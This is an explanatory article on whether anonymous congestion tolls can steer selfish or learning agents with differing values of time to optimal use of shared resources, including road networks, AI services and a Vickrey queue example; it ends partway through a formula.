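# Can tolls steer learning agents to the best use of shared resources when they value delay differently?

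## What is a toll meant to do for agents that share a resource?

Congestion pricing charges users for a shared resource that slows down as more of them use it, and roads are the standard example. A driver who joins a busy road sits in traffic and also slows everyone else slightly, but only the driver's own delay affects their choice of route. Economists call the delay to others an externality, a loss that falls on people who had no say in the decision. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) shows how large it can be with the example of a driver who takes the freeway to save a minute but adds a total of an hour to other people's trips. A toll charges drivers for the delay they cause others.

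The same reasoning applies to packets on a network link, jobs on a server and AI agents that call the same model. In each case, the hope is that a price can lead agents acting in their own interest to make the best overall use of the shared resource.

### Agents, links and delay

The usual model is a network of links in which each agent picks a route, a chain of links from its origin to its destination. Each link has a delay l(x) that depends on its load x, the amount of traffic on it, and a route's delay is the sum of its links' delays. In *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003) assume that a link's delay is never negative, varies continuously and never falls as the load rises. The traffic consists of a very large number of agents, each too small to affect congestion by itself.

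A Wardrop equilibrium is a flow in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing route. In 1952 the traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop stated the condition that all routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, describe it as the steady state reached once travellers have finished adjusting their routes to one another. It is closely related to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a network game, the Nash equilibrium approaches the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows.

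Beckmann and McGuire (1955) gave a numerical example in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*. Suppose traffic on a road moves at 30 miles per hour when the road carries 600 vehicles an hour. If 700 drivers an hour find the road worth taking at that speed, it fills up and traffic slows down; if only 500 do, traffic speeds up. The road is in equilibrium when exactly 600 drivers an hour find it worth taking at 30 miles per hour. Beckmann and McGuire excluded users large enough to change traffic conditions by themselves, such as large trucking firms and the armed forces.

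The delay optimum is the flow with the smallest total delay, counting every agent's delay equally. A central controller who assigned routes would aim for this flow, but agents who choose their own routes generally do not reach it.

### Pigou's two links

Two parallel links that together carry one unit of traffic show why. Link 1 has delay x, where x is the share of the traffic using it, and link 2 always has delay 1. Link 1 is never slower, so everyone ends up there, and the total delay is 1.

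If only a share x of the agents used link 1, the total delay would be x·x + (1 − x)·1. This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75. Half the agents would have their delay halved, and the other half would be no worse off. But the even split would not last, because any agent on link 2 could cut its delay from 1 to about 0.5 by moving to link 1.

Suppose link 1 has a toll of 0.5 and every agent counts one unit of money as equal to one unit of delay. Link 1 then costs x + 0.5 and link 2 costs 1. These costs are equal at x = 1/2, so the even split is now the equilibrium.

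The benefit of a toll depends on its size. A toll t between 0 and 1 leaves a share 1 − t of the traffic on link 1 and gives a total delay of 1 − t + t². The total is 0.8125 at t = 0.25, but at t = 1 link 1 is empty and the total is 1, the same as with no toll.

The agents are no better off at this point, because each still bears a cost of 1, toll included. The whole saving of 0.25 is in the revenue, since half the agents pay 0.5 each. If the planner, who sets the toll, returns that money in equal shares, everyone's cost drops to 0.75. *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (2003), Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden's survey of their own results, points out that a refund is not always feasible and that some tolls, such as an imposed wait, cannot be refunded at all. A toll of that kind on link 1 would move the traffic but leave the total cost unchanged.

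The possible gain from tolls depends on how delay grows with load. When every link's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its load, the total delay at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the optimum in any network, and the two links above reach that limit. Steeper delays can make the ratio arbitrarily large. Correa and Stier-Moses note that if link 1's delay is x raised to a high power, the optimum diverts a small fraction of the traffic and brings the total close to 0, while the equilibrium total stays at 1. The difference seems to be far smaller in real road networks. Boyles and colleagues cite analyses of Istanbul and Chicago and put the typical difference in total travel time at a few percent.

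### The marginal-cost toll

The 0.5 follows from a general rule. A link with load x produces a total delay of x·l(x). Add a little more traffic and the total grows at the rate

l(x) + x·l'(x),

where l'(x) is the rate at which the link's delay rises with its load. The first term is the delay the newcomer suffers. The second is the extra delay it causes, l'(x) for each of the x users on the link. The newcomer already takes the first term into account, so the toll has to supply the second: x·l'(x). This is the marginal-cost toll. On link 1 the delay is x, so l'(x) = 1, and at the optimal load of 1/2 the toll is 0.5. On link 2 the delay never changes and the toll is 0.

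The rule took several decades to reach that form. Arthur Pigou introduced the two roads, with carts on them, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He observed that shifting a few carts off the crowded road could greatly ease the trip for those left behind, and that a "rightly chosen" tax could bring about the shift. According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou used the roads to illustrate a mistaken claim about competitive industries with rising costs and was not really writing about traffic.

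Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the good road would charge the efficient toll anyway. This is true in the two-link example. An owner who charges t for link 1 attracts a share 1 − t of the traffic and collects t·(1 − t), which is largest at the efficient toll, t = 0.5. The argument depends on the other road having a constant delay, since that fixes the most any driver will pay. Pigou dropped the road example from the second edition. A. A. Walters revived it in 1954 as an argument about real congestion and suggested a special licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., nearly fifty years before the city introduced a similar charge.

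Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten extended the analysis from two roads to any network in 1956. Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies*, quote the 1956 proposal for "efficiency tolls", which charge each road user an amount "equal to his contribution to the total cost of others". Without tolls, selfish agents reach an equilibrium that minimises the sum, over all links, of the area under the delay curve from zero to the link's load. This sum has no natural meaning and differs from total delay. A marginal-cost toll changes the cost of using a link with load x from its delay l(x) to l(x) + x·l'(x), and the area under the new curve is x·l(x), the link's total delay. Agents who pay this toll on every link therefore minimise total delay while each looks after its own cost.

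A planner can apply the rule by working out the optimal flow first and posting fixed tolls, such as 0.5 on link 1, or by letting each toll vary with the load. If the toll on link 1 is always x, the link's delay plus toll is 2x, which equals 1 at the same even split. Setting a varying toll requires only the load and the delay function of the link it applies to. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) calls a toll function "local" if it depends only on its own resource. It studies local tolls for a finite number of agents, where they offer guarantees similar to those of tolls that use information about the whole system.

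Both versions assume that the planner can charge on every congested link. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten already saw that this was impractical and that the best tolls change when some roads must stay free. For instance, a toll road that competes with a congested free road should charge less than the rule implies.

### Value of time and implementable flows

An agent needs a rate of exchange to compare delay, measured in minutes, with tolls, measured in money. Its value of time is the money it would pay to avoid one unit of delay, and its cost is its value of time multiplied by its delay, plus the tolls it pays. Beckmann and McGuire argued that every road user has such a value, even if they couldn't state it, because consistent choices among routes imply one. A haulier's value of time is nearly explicit, since it is the driver's wages plus the cost of time to the cargo. If every agent on the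 two links valued a unit of delay at 2, link 1 would cost 2x plus the toll and link 2 would cost 2, so a toll of 1 would split the traffic evenly. A toll of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the agents on link 1. It is harder to determine whether a single toll can serve agents with different values of time.

Steering agents to the best use of shared resources is harder here because the tolls are anonymous. An anonymous toll is the same for every agent using a given resource at a given time, whatever the agent's type or destination. A toll booth and a posted price per request both work this way, and the planner doesn't need to know who is paying.

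A flow is implementable if some anonymous, non-negative tolls make it an equilibrium. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, 2026) asks whether such tolls exist for the flow a planner wants when traffic varies over time. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (2025) instead fixes constant tolls and studies the equilibrium that follows. On Pigou's links every split is implementable, since a toll of 1 − x on link 1 produces a share x there. This includes the wasteful split in which nobody uses link 1, so an implementable flow is not necessarily a good one. Some flows are not implementable. If part of the traffic reaches its destination, drives round a loop that takes time and comes back, no such tolls can keep it on the loop, because an agent that stops on first arrival saves the delay and never pays more. Tolls that vary over time can keep traffic on a loop earlier in the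 trip, since a high toll further on can make it worth arriving there later.

### From roads to AI services

A learned agent gets its behaviour from training or repeated trial. Examples are a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its choices to raise a numerical reward, and an agent built on a language model. When many learned agents share computing resources, the road model fits if the following correspondences hold.

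| Road network | Shared AI service | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Link | A model, tool or machine that many agents use | Its delay depends on its own load |
| Route | The chain of calls that completes a task | The agent can choose between chains, and delays along a chain add up |
| Travel time | Latency, the wait between request and response | It does not fall as load rises |
| Driver | An agent, or a single request | Each is small beside the total load |
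| Toll | A price, or a penalty term in the reward | It enters the agent's own objective |

Engineers have applied the road model to machines before. Internet routers send traffic along the shortest path they can compute. If each router reports its current delay as the length of its links, the stable points of this procedure are exactly the equilibria of the road model. Cole and colleagues note this in their survey and list what could go wrong. A machine may favour its own traffic over traffic it forwards, its information about delays may be wrong, or the procedure may never settle, which is one of the main reasons delay-based routing is uncommon on the Internet. All of these are concerns for AI agents too.

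The claim in the first row of the table can also fail. Two models that run on the same hardware slow each other down, as traffic on crossing streets does, so each model's delay depends on both loads. Correa and Stier-Moses explain that equilibria can still exist, but the minimisation argument behind the marginal-cost toll holds only if the two effects are symmetric.

The last row matters most because a toll acts only on agents whose objective includes it. If developers train an agent only to finish tasks quickly and the invoice goes to the company that runs it, the price of a call doesn't affect which model the agent calls, unless the company changes the reward or caps the spending. The two-link example shows how large a share of indifferent agents is too many. Suppose a share p of the agents ignore the toll of 0.5 and always take link 1. As long as p is at most one half, the others compensate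 by using link 2 more, and the split stays even. Beyond one half, all the agents that respond to the toll are already on link 2. With p = 0.8, link 1 carries 0.8 of the traffic, the total delay is 0.84, and no higher toll improves it. Cole and colleagues therefore require every agent to have some sensitivity to tolls, and remark that without roughly this condition optimal tolls can fail to exist even on two links.

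### Three separate questions

When agents are identical and flows are steady, the marginal-cost toll is a suitable toll. Whether a suitable toll exists must be answered separately when agents value time differently, when queues form, or when there are several destinations.

An equilibrium is a flow that agents have no reason to leave, but learning agents may never reach it. Take the two links with the correct toll of 0.5, and let every agent choose each day the link that had the lower delay plus toll the day before. If all of them used link 1 yesterday, its delay plus toll was 1.5, so today all of them use link 2, and tomorrow they all go back. The total delay is 1 every day, the same as with no toll. An even split is particularly hard for identical agents to reach, since it requires copies of the same program to do different things. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative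 Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that language-model agents steered by prompts alone have trouble reaching stable outcomes, especially when the equilibrium requires them to randomise. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had such agents play a routing game, without tolls, over many rounds. Play came closer to equilibrium when the prompt summarised past rounds, gave each agent its regret (how much better the best choice would have done) instead of its raw payoff, and left out most of what the others had chosen.

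Calculating the toll of 0.5 requires both delay functions and every agent's value of time, which the planner may not know. A planner who assumes a value of 1 when the true value is 2 still sets the toll at 0.5. Three quarters of the traffic then takes link 1, and the total delay is 0.8125. The error is in the toll, since the agents behave exactly as the model predicts.

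## Can one price work when agents value delay differently?

Every agent faces the same posted toll, but some value a minute of delay more than others. A request with a user waiting for the answer is more urgent than a batch job that has until morning, and a driver late for a flight will pay more to save ten minutes than one going home. When flows are steady, one anonymous toll per link can still produce the best flow if every agent cares about money at least a little. The planner first has to decide which flow is best, because there are two candidates when agents value time differently.

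### Two kinds of optimum

The delay optimum minimises total delay, with every agent's minute counted equally. The value-weighted optimum minimises the total after multiplying each agent's delay by its value of time. If all agents have the same value of time, the weighted total is a fixed multiple of total delay, so the two optima are the same. Otherwise they can differ. Guo and Yang (2009), in *User Heterogeneity and Bi-criteria System Optimum*, consider both measures useful. They think the value-weighted total is better from an economic viewpoint, while total delay is the traditional measure in transport engineering and roughly determines the traffic's exhaust emissions. Since values of time depend partly on income, the value-weighted optimum gives more weight to richer people's time.

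The delay that an agent causes others can also be measured in minutes or in money. On a link with load x and delay l(x), one more agent delays the others by x·l'(x) in total. This costs them W·l'(x) in money, where W is the sum of the values of time of everyone on the link.

The marginal-cost toll for the value-weighted optimum is therefore W·l'(x). It does not depend on the newcomer's value of time, so everyone on the link can pay the same amount. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, credit this result to Dial and note that it holds for any number of origins and destinations, but only for this objective.

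The same reasoning fails for the delay optimum. There the toll must be equivalent to x·l'(x) units of delay for each agent. For an agent with value of time v, that toll is v·x·l'(x), so agents who value time differently need different tolls. Early work used a separate toll for each type, so the planner would have to recognise an agent's type whenever the agent entered a link.

Even when the goal is the value-weighted optimum, a marginal-cost toll that varies with the load can leave traffic at the wrong flow. Suppose two links both have delay x, and half the agents value delay at 2 and half at 0.5. If each link carries the same mix, both have a delay of 0.5 and a toll of 0.625, so nobody has a reason to move. The value-weighted total delay is then 0.625. The optimum is about 0.59, with 0.41 of the traffic on one link, all of it high-value, and everyone else on the other. Guo and Yang explain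 that the weighted total is not a convex function of the flow, so a flow can satisfy the local conditions for an optimum without being one. In this example, a planner can avoid the wrong flow by computing the tolls at the true optimum and posting them as fixed amounts (about 0.81 and 0.44).

### Two mixed populations on Pigou's links

In the earlier example with link delays x and 1, a toll of 0.5 on link 1 is right when all agents value a unit of delay at 1, but it is too low when 70% value it at 2 and the other 30% at 0.5. Low-value agents stay on link 2, since even an empty link 1 would save them only delay worth 0.5. A high-value agent on link 1 saves delay worth 2·(1 − x), which is more than the toll as long as x is below 0.75. All the high-value agents therefore use link 1, and the total delay is 0.7·0.7 + 0.3 = 0.79.

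A toll of 1 corrects this. High-value agents are indifferent between the links when 2·(1 − x) = 1, so half the traffic uses link 1 and the total delay falls to its minimum of 0.75. This split is also the value-weighted optimum, and the toll equals W·l'(x), because the 0.5 of traffic on link 1 consists entirely of agents who value delay at 2.

If the shares are reversed, only 30% of the agents have the high value. The delay optimum still puts half the traffic on link 1, but the agents at the margin are now low-value ones. They are indifferent between the links when the toll is 0.5·(1 − 0.5) = 0.25. All the high-value agents use link 1, and low-value agents make up the remaining 0.2 of its 0.5 load.

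The value-weighted optimum instead reserves link 1 for the high-value agents and puts 0.3 of the traffic there, which gives the link a delay of 0.3. Without a toll, a low-value agent would gain 0.35 by moving to link 1, and a high-value agent would lose 1.4 by leaving it. Any toll on link 1 from 0.35 to 1.4 therefore gives neither type a reason to switch.

| Share of agents with value 2 | Toll on link 1 | Load on link 1 | Total delay | Value-weighted delay |
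|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.35 to 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

With two types of agent, traffic responds to a toll in stages, which explains the wide range in the last row. When 70% of agents have the high value, the low-value agents leave link 1 as the toll rises to 0.15. Traffic then stays the same until the toll exceeds 0.6, when high-value agents begin to leave. A planner who raised the toll from 0.2 to 0.5 and saw no effect might conclude that tolls had stopped working, when the right toll was higher.

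Jelinek, Klaas and Schäfer (2014), in *Computing Optimal Tolls with Arc Restrictions and Heterogeneous Players*, prove that tolls can produce a flow on parallel links exactly when no agent is on a slower link than an agent with a lower value of time. They also show how to compute the smallest tolls that work. With two links, the smallest toll on the faster link is the difference in delay multiplied by the highest value of time among agents on the slower link. This gives 0.5·2 = 1 for the 70% population, 0.5·0.5 = 0.25 for the delay optimum of the 30% population, and 0.7·0.5 = 0.35 for its value-weighted optimum.

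Sorting agents by how much they value delay lowers the value-weighted total delay. If a controller filled link 1 to 0.5 with agents chosen at random from the 30% population, total delay would be 0.75 and the value-weighted total would be about 0.71. A toll of 0.25 produces the same loads but a weighted total of 0.60, because the agents with most to lose from delay choose the faster link. Guo and Yang prove that in any network, whatever loads an anonymous toll produces, the agents distribute themselves so that the value-weighted total is as small as those loads allow. The planner can therefore set target loads for the links and let the agents decide who uses each one.

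### Does a suitable toll always exist?

The two-link case can be solved by hand. In a large network, an agent's route may cross many tolled links, and a toll that is right for one type might push another type onto the wrong route. Cole and colleagues proved in 2003 that when all agents share one origin and one destination, some set of anonymous tolls always makes the delay optimum an equilibrium. The only other condition on the agents is that they all be sensitive to money.

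The argument starts with a planner who raises a link's toll when its load is above target and lowers it when the load is below, keeping every toll between zero and a ceiling T. The new tolls vary continuously with the old ones. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies to any continuous map from a box into itself, therefore guarantees at least one set of tolls that the adjustment leaves unchanged. At those tolls, each link either carries its target load, is overloaded with its toll at T, or is underloaded with its toll at zero.

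Most of the proof rules out the stuck links. Because all traffic has the same origin and destination, the same amount must cross every cut between them. Any cut with an overloaded link therefore also has an underloaded one, which is free. Cole and colleagues use a series of these free links to compare tolls on either side of the overloaded link. If T is high enough, the comparison leads to a contradiction, because the lowest total toll from the origin would have to rise across the overloaded link by at most two thirds of T and also by at least eleven twelfths of T. A ceiling of 3n³ times the longest link delay times the highest value of time is sufficient, where n is the number of junctions. For the two links this comes to 48, although a toll of 1 is enough.

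A proof of this kind shows that a toll exists, but not how to find it or whether a planner who kept adjusting tolls would ever settle on it. Cole and colleagues also left open whether the result holds when agents have different origins and destinations. Three papers showed in 2004 that it does. Yang and Huang (2004), in *The multi-class, multi-criteria traffic network equilibrium and systems optimum problem*, studied whether uniform tolls can support an optimum measured in time or in money, and Guo and Yang report that Yang and Huang found such tolls for both. Fleischer and colleagues proved a more general theorem. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2004), in *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, independently proved the result for the delay optimum. All three papers used linear programming instead of the fixed-point argument, which gives a planner a way to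 compute the tolls.

### Reading the tolls off a linear programme

We choose a target load u for each link and hold the link's delay fixed at d = l(u), the delay that this load produces, regardless of the actual traffic. We then assign every agent a route from its own origin to its destination so that the value-weighted delay is as small as possible and no link carries more than its target load. With a finite number of types, this is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear.

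Every linear programme has a dual problem, which attaches a price to each constraint. The price of a link's load limit, λ, is never negative and measures how much the value-weighted delay would fall if the limit rose slightly. By a standard theorem, at the optimum an agent with value of time v uses only routes that minimise the sum of v·d + λ over their links. If λ is the toll, that sum is the agent's cost, so every agent is already on a cheapest route. The toll is anonymous, meaning the same for every agent, because each limit applies to the total load on a link.

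For the population with 30% high-value agents and a target of 0.5 on each link, the frozen delays are 0.5 on link 1 and 1 on link 2. The programme assigns link 1 first to high-value agents, who gain 1 each from using it, and then to low-value agents, who gain 0.25 each. If the limit on link 1 rose slightly, a few more low-value agents could move there and gain 0.25 each, so the price is 0.25. With a target of 0.3 on link 1, the high-value agents fill it exactly. Raising the limit slightly would let a few low-value agents move there and gain 0.35 each, while lowering it slightly would displace a few high-value agents, who would lose 1.4 each. The price can therefore be anywhere between 0.35 and 1.4, which explains the range of tolls.

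The argument still has a gap, because the frozen delays are the true delays only if every link carries its full target load, and the programme allows smaller loads. Fleischer and colleagues close the gap by requiring the target to be minimal, meaning that no other way of making the same trips puts less load on some link without putting more on another. Every solution to the programme then uses the whole target. A delay optimum is minimal whenever delays rise with load, since a flow with less load on one link and no more on the others would have a smaller total delay.

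If a target is not minimal, it may be impossible to produce with tolls alone. Suppose equal groups of agents start from towns A and B, and all of them are going to C. The road from A to C takes 2 units of time, the road from B to C takes 1, and crossing between A and B takes 0.2 in either direction. The target has everyone from A crossing to B and everyone from B crossing to A before going on to C. This is not minimal, because the agents could all drive straight to C and leave the crossing empty. If every agent values a unit of delay at 1, no toll can produce the target. Agents from A cross only if the road from B to C costs at least 0.2 less than the road from A to C, counting both delay and tolls. Agents from B cross only if it costs at least 0.2 more, so both groups cannot be willing to cross. The planner would have to pay them to do so, for instance by giving 0.2 to everyone who crosses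 and charging a toll of 1 on the road from B to C. Guo and Yang prove that tolls and payments together can produce any feasible loads.

With different values of time, the same target can be implemented without payments. Suppose agents from A value delay at 2, agents from B value it at 0.5, and the road from B has a toll of 1. Counting both delay and toll, an agent from A has a total cost of 3.4 if it crosses and 4 if it drives straight on. An agent from B has a total cost of 1.1 if it crosses and 1.5 if it stays on its own road. Everyone crosses, because the agents from A, who live beside the slow road, value the fast road more. Minimality is therefore sufficient for a toll to exist but not always necessary.

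The exception matters because a value-weighted optimum may itself involve such crossing, for example if the road from B slows sharply once it carries more than one group. Guo and Yang avoid this problem by considering flows at which neither total delay nor value-weighted delay can fall unless the other rises. Suppose the programme took the loads of such a flow as its targets and left some link below its target. The true delays would then be no longer than the frozen ones, so total delay would be lower and value-weighted delay no higher. This contradicts the assumption about the flow, so the programme must meet the target on every link. Suitable tolls therefore exist for both optima and the compromises between them, since all are flows of this kind.

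A toll that makes the target an equilibrium might still allow other equilibria. Guo and Yang show that when there are finitely many types and every delay strictly increases with load, a given set of tolls leads to only one set of loads, so the target is the only possible result. Graf and colleagues describe the steady case as completely characterised and extend the programme to flows that vary over time, which involve infinitely many variables.

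### Continuous values and optional trips

The existence result also holds when values of time vary continuously, as they do in reality, provided the number of trips is fixed. Cole and colleagues show this for one origin and destination by approximating the continuous distribution with finer and finer steps. Fleischer and colleagues do the same for many origins and destinations. Their bound on the tolls does not depend on the number of types, so the tolls stay within a fixed range as the steps get finer, and some sequence of them converges. In their 2003 paper, Cole and colleagues could not rule out that, with continuous values, the right toll also permits a worse equilibrium, though on parallel links it does not.

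Optional trips are a more serious problem. *Bi-Criteria System Optimum Traffic Assignment in Networks With Continuous Value of Time* allows a continuous range of values and elastic demand, meaning that agents may decide not to travel, and derives conditions under which the optimum is also an equilibrium. A single link with delay x shows that some condition is needed even with two types of agent. Suppose half the agents value delay at 2 and half at 0.5, and within each half the longest delay an agent would accept for the trip is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

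If the planner measures welfare in units of delay, then in the best outcome agents travel only if they would accept a delay of more than 2/3. One third of the agents then travel, and the delay is 1/3. To keep the rest at home, the toll has to be equivalent to another 1/3 of delay. No single toll can do this for both types, because that delay is worth 2/3 in money to a high-value agent and 1/6 to a low-value one. On a road where everyone must travel, the toll only has to put the right number of agents on each link, and the agents can sort themselves. Here agents can also stay at home, so the toll has to set the same cutoff for travelling for both types.

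The conflict disappears when the planner measures delay in money, since the marginal-cost toll W·l'(x) is then correct for everyone. It also disappears when agents differ only in how much they value the trip. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) works through such a case on one link with delay x, where the standard marginal-cost toll produces the social optimum. The exception therefore comes from combining optional trips with an objective that ignores differences in the value of time, whether or not those values are continuous.

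### How far apart are the two optima?

A planner who minimizes total delay gives up some value-weighted performance, and vice versa. For the 30% population, the value-weighted total is 13% above its minimum at the delay optimum (0.60 against 0.53), and total delay is 5% above its minimum at the value-weighted optimum (0.79 against 0.75).

Guo and Yang give an example in which the difference is much larger. Two groups of drivers can share a fast link whose delay rises with the fourth power of its load, and each group also has its own slow road. The first group has 2.6 units of traffic, a value of time of 1 and a slow road that takes 40. The second has 2 units of traffic, a value of time of 4 and a slow road that takes 25. A planner minimising total delay gives the shared link to the first group, because its slow road takes longer. A planner minimising value-weighted delay gives the link to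 the second group, because its time is worth more. The first arrangement has a total delay of 73 and a value-weighted delay of 223, compared with 112.8 and 139.2 in the second. Total delay is therefore 1.55 times as high in the second arrangement as in the first, and value-weighted delay is 1.60 times as high in the first as in the second.

Guo and Yang prove a limit on this disagreement. The product of the two factors is at most the highest average value of time for any origin and destination, divided by the lowest value of time of any agent. In their example, the product is 2.48 and the limit is 4. For the 30% population on Pigou's links, the product is about 1.19 and the limit is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

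The bound follows from two inequalities, one applied at each optimum. Value-weighted delay is at least total delay multiplied by the lowest value of time. Under an anonymous toll, it is also at most total delay multiplied by the highest average value of time for any trip, because among agents making the same trip, those with higher values take the faster routes. The bound does not depend on the shape of the network or on how delay grows, so a planner can calculate it from the values of time alone. It is informative when those values are close together but of very little use when they range over a factor of a hundred.

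### How large can the tolls and payments get?

The theorems don't cover whether anyone would tolerate the tolls. In the 70% population, the toll that produces the delay optimum is half the high value of time. If that value were 200 instead of 2, the toll would be 100. In the limit, as that value approached infinity, the high-value agents would not care about money at all, and the result would fail. In the 30% population, the toll stays at 0.25 no matter how large the high value is, because link 1 has room for all the high-value agents.

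For general networks, Fleischer and colleagues prove an upper bound on the tolls that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but not with the number of agents or of origins and destinations. They also describe a congestion game, more general than a road network, in which the tolls must be exponentially large. When there is only one origin and destination, however, tolls proportional to the longest delay in the optimal flow are enough, according to a later result by Fleischer that Jelinek and colleagues cite.

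Jelinek and colleagues show that finding the best tolls is NP-hard when tolls have upper limits, even with one origin and destination and delays that rise linearly. An efficient method for large networks is therefore unlikely to exist. The answer is easy to see on Pigou's links. With the 70% population and a cap of 0.5, any toll from 0.15 to 0.5 achieves the best total delay, which is 0.79.

Payments can cancel out the time saved even when each toll is moderate. If all agents value delay at 1 and link 1's delay is x raised to a high power, the right toll removes almost all the delay, but delay plus toll still comes to 1 for an agent on link 1, and nearly all of that is toll.

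Cole and colleagues identify exactly the populations for which payments stay within a fixed multiple of total delay in every network. The values of time must extend all the way down towards zero, with enough agents near the bottom. Those agents take the slow routes in return for very small savings, so the tolls on the fast routes can be low. In one such population, the highest value of time is 1 and a share √s of agents have values below s. Payments then never need to exceed total delay, if each agent's payment is converted into delay at that agent's own value of time. No population with a finite number of types qualifies, so in most settings the optimal tolls can be costly.

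When agents value delay differently, a toll can also leave some of them better off before any refund. In the 30% population, a toll of 0.25 reduces a high-value agent's cost from 2 to 1.25 and leaves a low-value agent's cost at 0.5. The lowest toll that produces the value-weighted optimum, 0.35, reduces the high-value agent's cost to 0.95, while the highest, 1.4, leaves it at 2. Traffic is the same at both tolls, so the choice between them only affects who keeps the gain. As Cole and colleagues point out, linear inequalities describe the set of suitable tolls in larger networks, so the planner can choose the tolls with the smallest total payments.

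In *Congestion Pricing for Efficiency and Equity*, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) examined these trade-offs in a model of the San Francisco Bay Area's freeways, with 17 locations and three groups of travellers whose values of time they inferred from income. Uniform tolls on all links minimized total travel time, as the theory predicts, but the time saved was small, since total travel time without tolls was only 4% above the minimum. Of the four schemes tested, this one collected the most revenue and was the only one that did not lower travel costs for every group compared with the existing charge of $7 on each bridge. Schemes that charged each group a different price spread the costs more evenly, but such tolls are not anonymous.

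### Beyond roads and beyond small agents

The linear programme fixes all delays before anyone chooses a route, so it doesn't matter how those delays arose. Harks and Schwarz (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Pricing in Nonconvex Resource Allocation Games*, use this to extend the theorem to resources in general. Each type of agent can have its own delay function, and a resource's delay can depend on the load on other resources. Every minimal target is still implementable. This covers AI models that slow each other down on shared hardware, even when the effects are unequal and the minimisation argument behind the marginal-cost toll fails.

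A unique equilibrium is harder to ensure in this setting. Suppose two models on the same machine share one unit of traffic, and each model's delay equals its own load plus twice the other's. The delay is 1 if all the traffic uses one model and 1.5 if it splits evenly. Both outcomes are equilibria without a toll, so a planner can't ensure the better one just by checking that it is an equilibrium. A toll above 1 on one model removes the even split, because agents then prefer the other model however the traffic is divided.

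Harks and Schwarz also give an exact test for whether a target is implementable. The frozen problem must have a solution that uses the full target on every resource, and there must be prices at which the dual problem reaches the same optimal value. Both conditions always hold when agents are very small and the target is minimal. A target that is not minimal always fails the test when all agents face the same positive cost per unit of each resource, as with the towns whose agents all valued delay equally.

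When agents cannot split their demand, even a minimal target can be impossible to enforce with prices. Harks and Schwarz construct a case with two agents and eight resources. In the target, one agent uses resources 1 to 4 and the other uses 5 to 8. Each agent also has two alternatives that use three resources each. Any other combination of choices overloads some resource, so the target is minimal. But if each agent could divide its demand equally among its three options, no resource would carry more than it does in the target, and four would carry a third less. At any positive prices, this mixture would cost less in total than the target. At least one agent must therefore have a cheaper option than the one the target assigns to it, so no set of prices will keep both agents on their assigned resources.

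## How does a toll replace a queue?

In the steady-flow model each link carries a constant load, but real demand comes in peaks. Commuters want to reach work at nine, and many users of a computing service may want their results before the same deadline. In a dynamic flow, traffic rates vary over time, so the congestion agents meet depends on when they arrive. They can then avoid congestion by changing when they travel as well as which route they take, and the planner can vary the toll over the day.

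### The Vickrey queue

The economist William Vickrey introduced the standard model of peak congestion in 1969. A Vickrey queue is a link with a fixed free travel time and a fixed capacity, which is the highest rate at which traffic can leave it. Arrivals above capacity wait in first-in, first-out order. For an agent that joins at time t, the travel time is

free travel time + q(t)/s,

where q(t) is the number of agents already waiting and s is the capacity. If 12 jobs are waiting for a machine that completes one a minute, the next job waits 12 minutes. Nothing in the model is random, unlike at a real server, where irregular arrivals can cause waiting even below capacity.

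On Pigou's link 1, the only way to reduce delay is to send some agents to the slower link. Waiting in a Vickrey queue, by contrast, is pure waste, because the link works at full capacity whenever any job is waiting, however long the queue is. If each job joined just as its turn came up, none would wait and all would finish when they did before.

On city streets, a queue can reduce the flow of traffic as well as waste drivers' time. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) points out that the rate at which traffic gets through a road system falls once the system is too densely packed, an effect the basic model leaves out.

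### Sixty jobs and one machine

Suppose 60 jobs need a machine that completes one a minute, and all of them would ideally finish at noon. The penalty per minute is 1 for waiting, 0.5 for finishing early and 2 for finishing late. The machine needs an hour for all the jobs, so nearly all must finish early or late.

In a dynamic equilibrium, almost every agent uses a lowest-cost route for its departure time, tolls included. Here the agents also choose their departure time, so no job can lower its cost by joining the queue at another time. The first and last jobs to finish don't wait, and their costs must be equal. This puts the first at 11:12, 48 minutes early, and the last at 12:12, 12 minutes late. Those two jobs and every job in between have a cost of 24. A job that finishes 20 minutes early has a cost of 10 for being early and waits 14 minutes, while one that finishes at noon waits 24 minutes.

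To produce these waits, jobs join at two a minute from 11:12 to 11:36, when the queue reaches 24 jobs. After that, one job joins every three minutes and the queue shrinks to zero at 12:12. The total cost is 60·24 = 1,440. Being early or late costs an average of 12 per job, or 720 in total, and queueing accounts for the other 720.

With N jobs, an earliness cost of β and a lateness cost of γ, each job's cost is

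βγ/(β + γ) · N/s.

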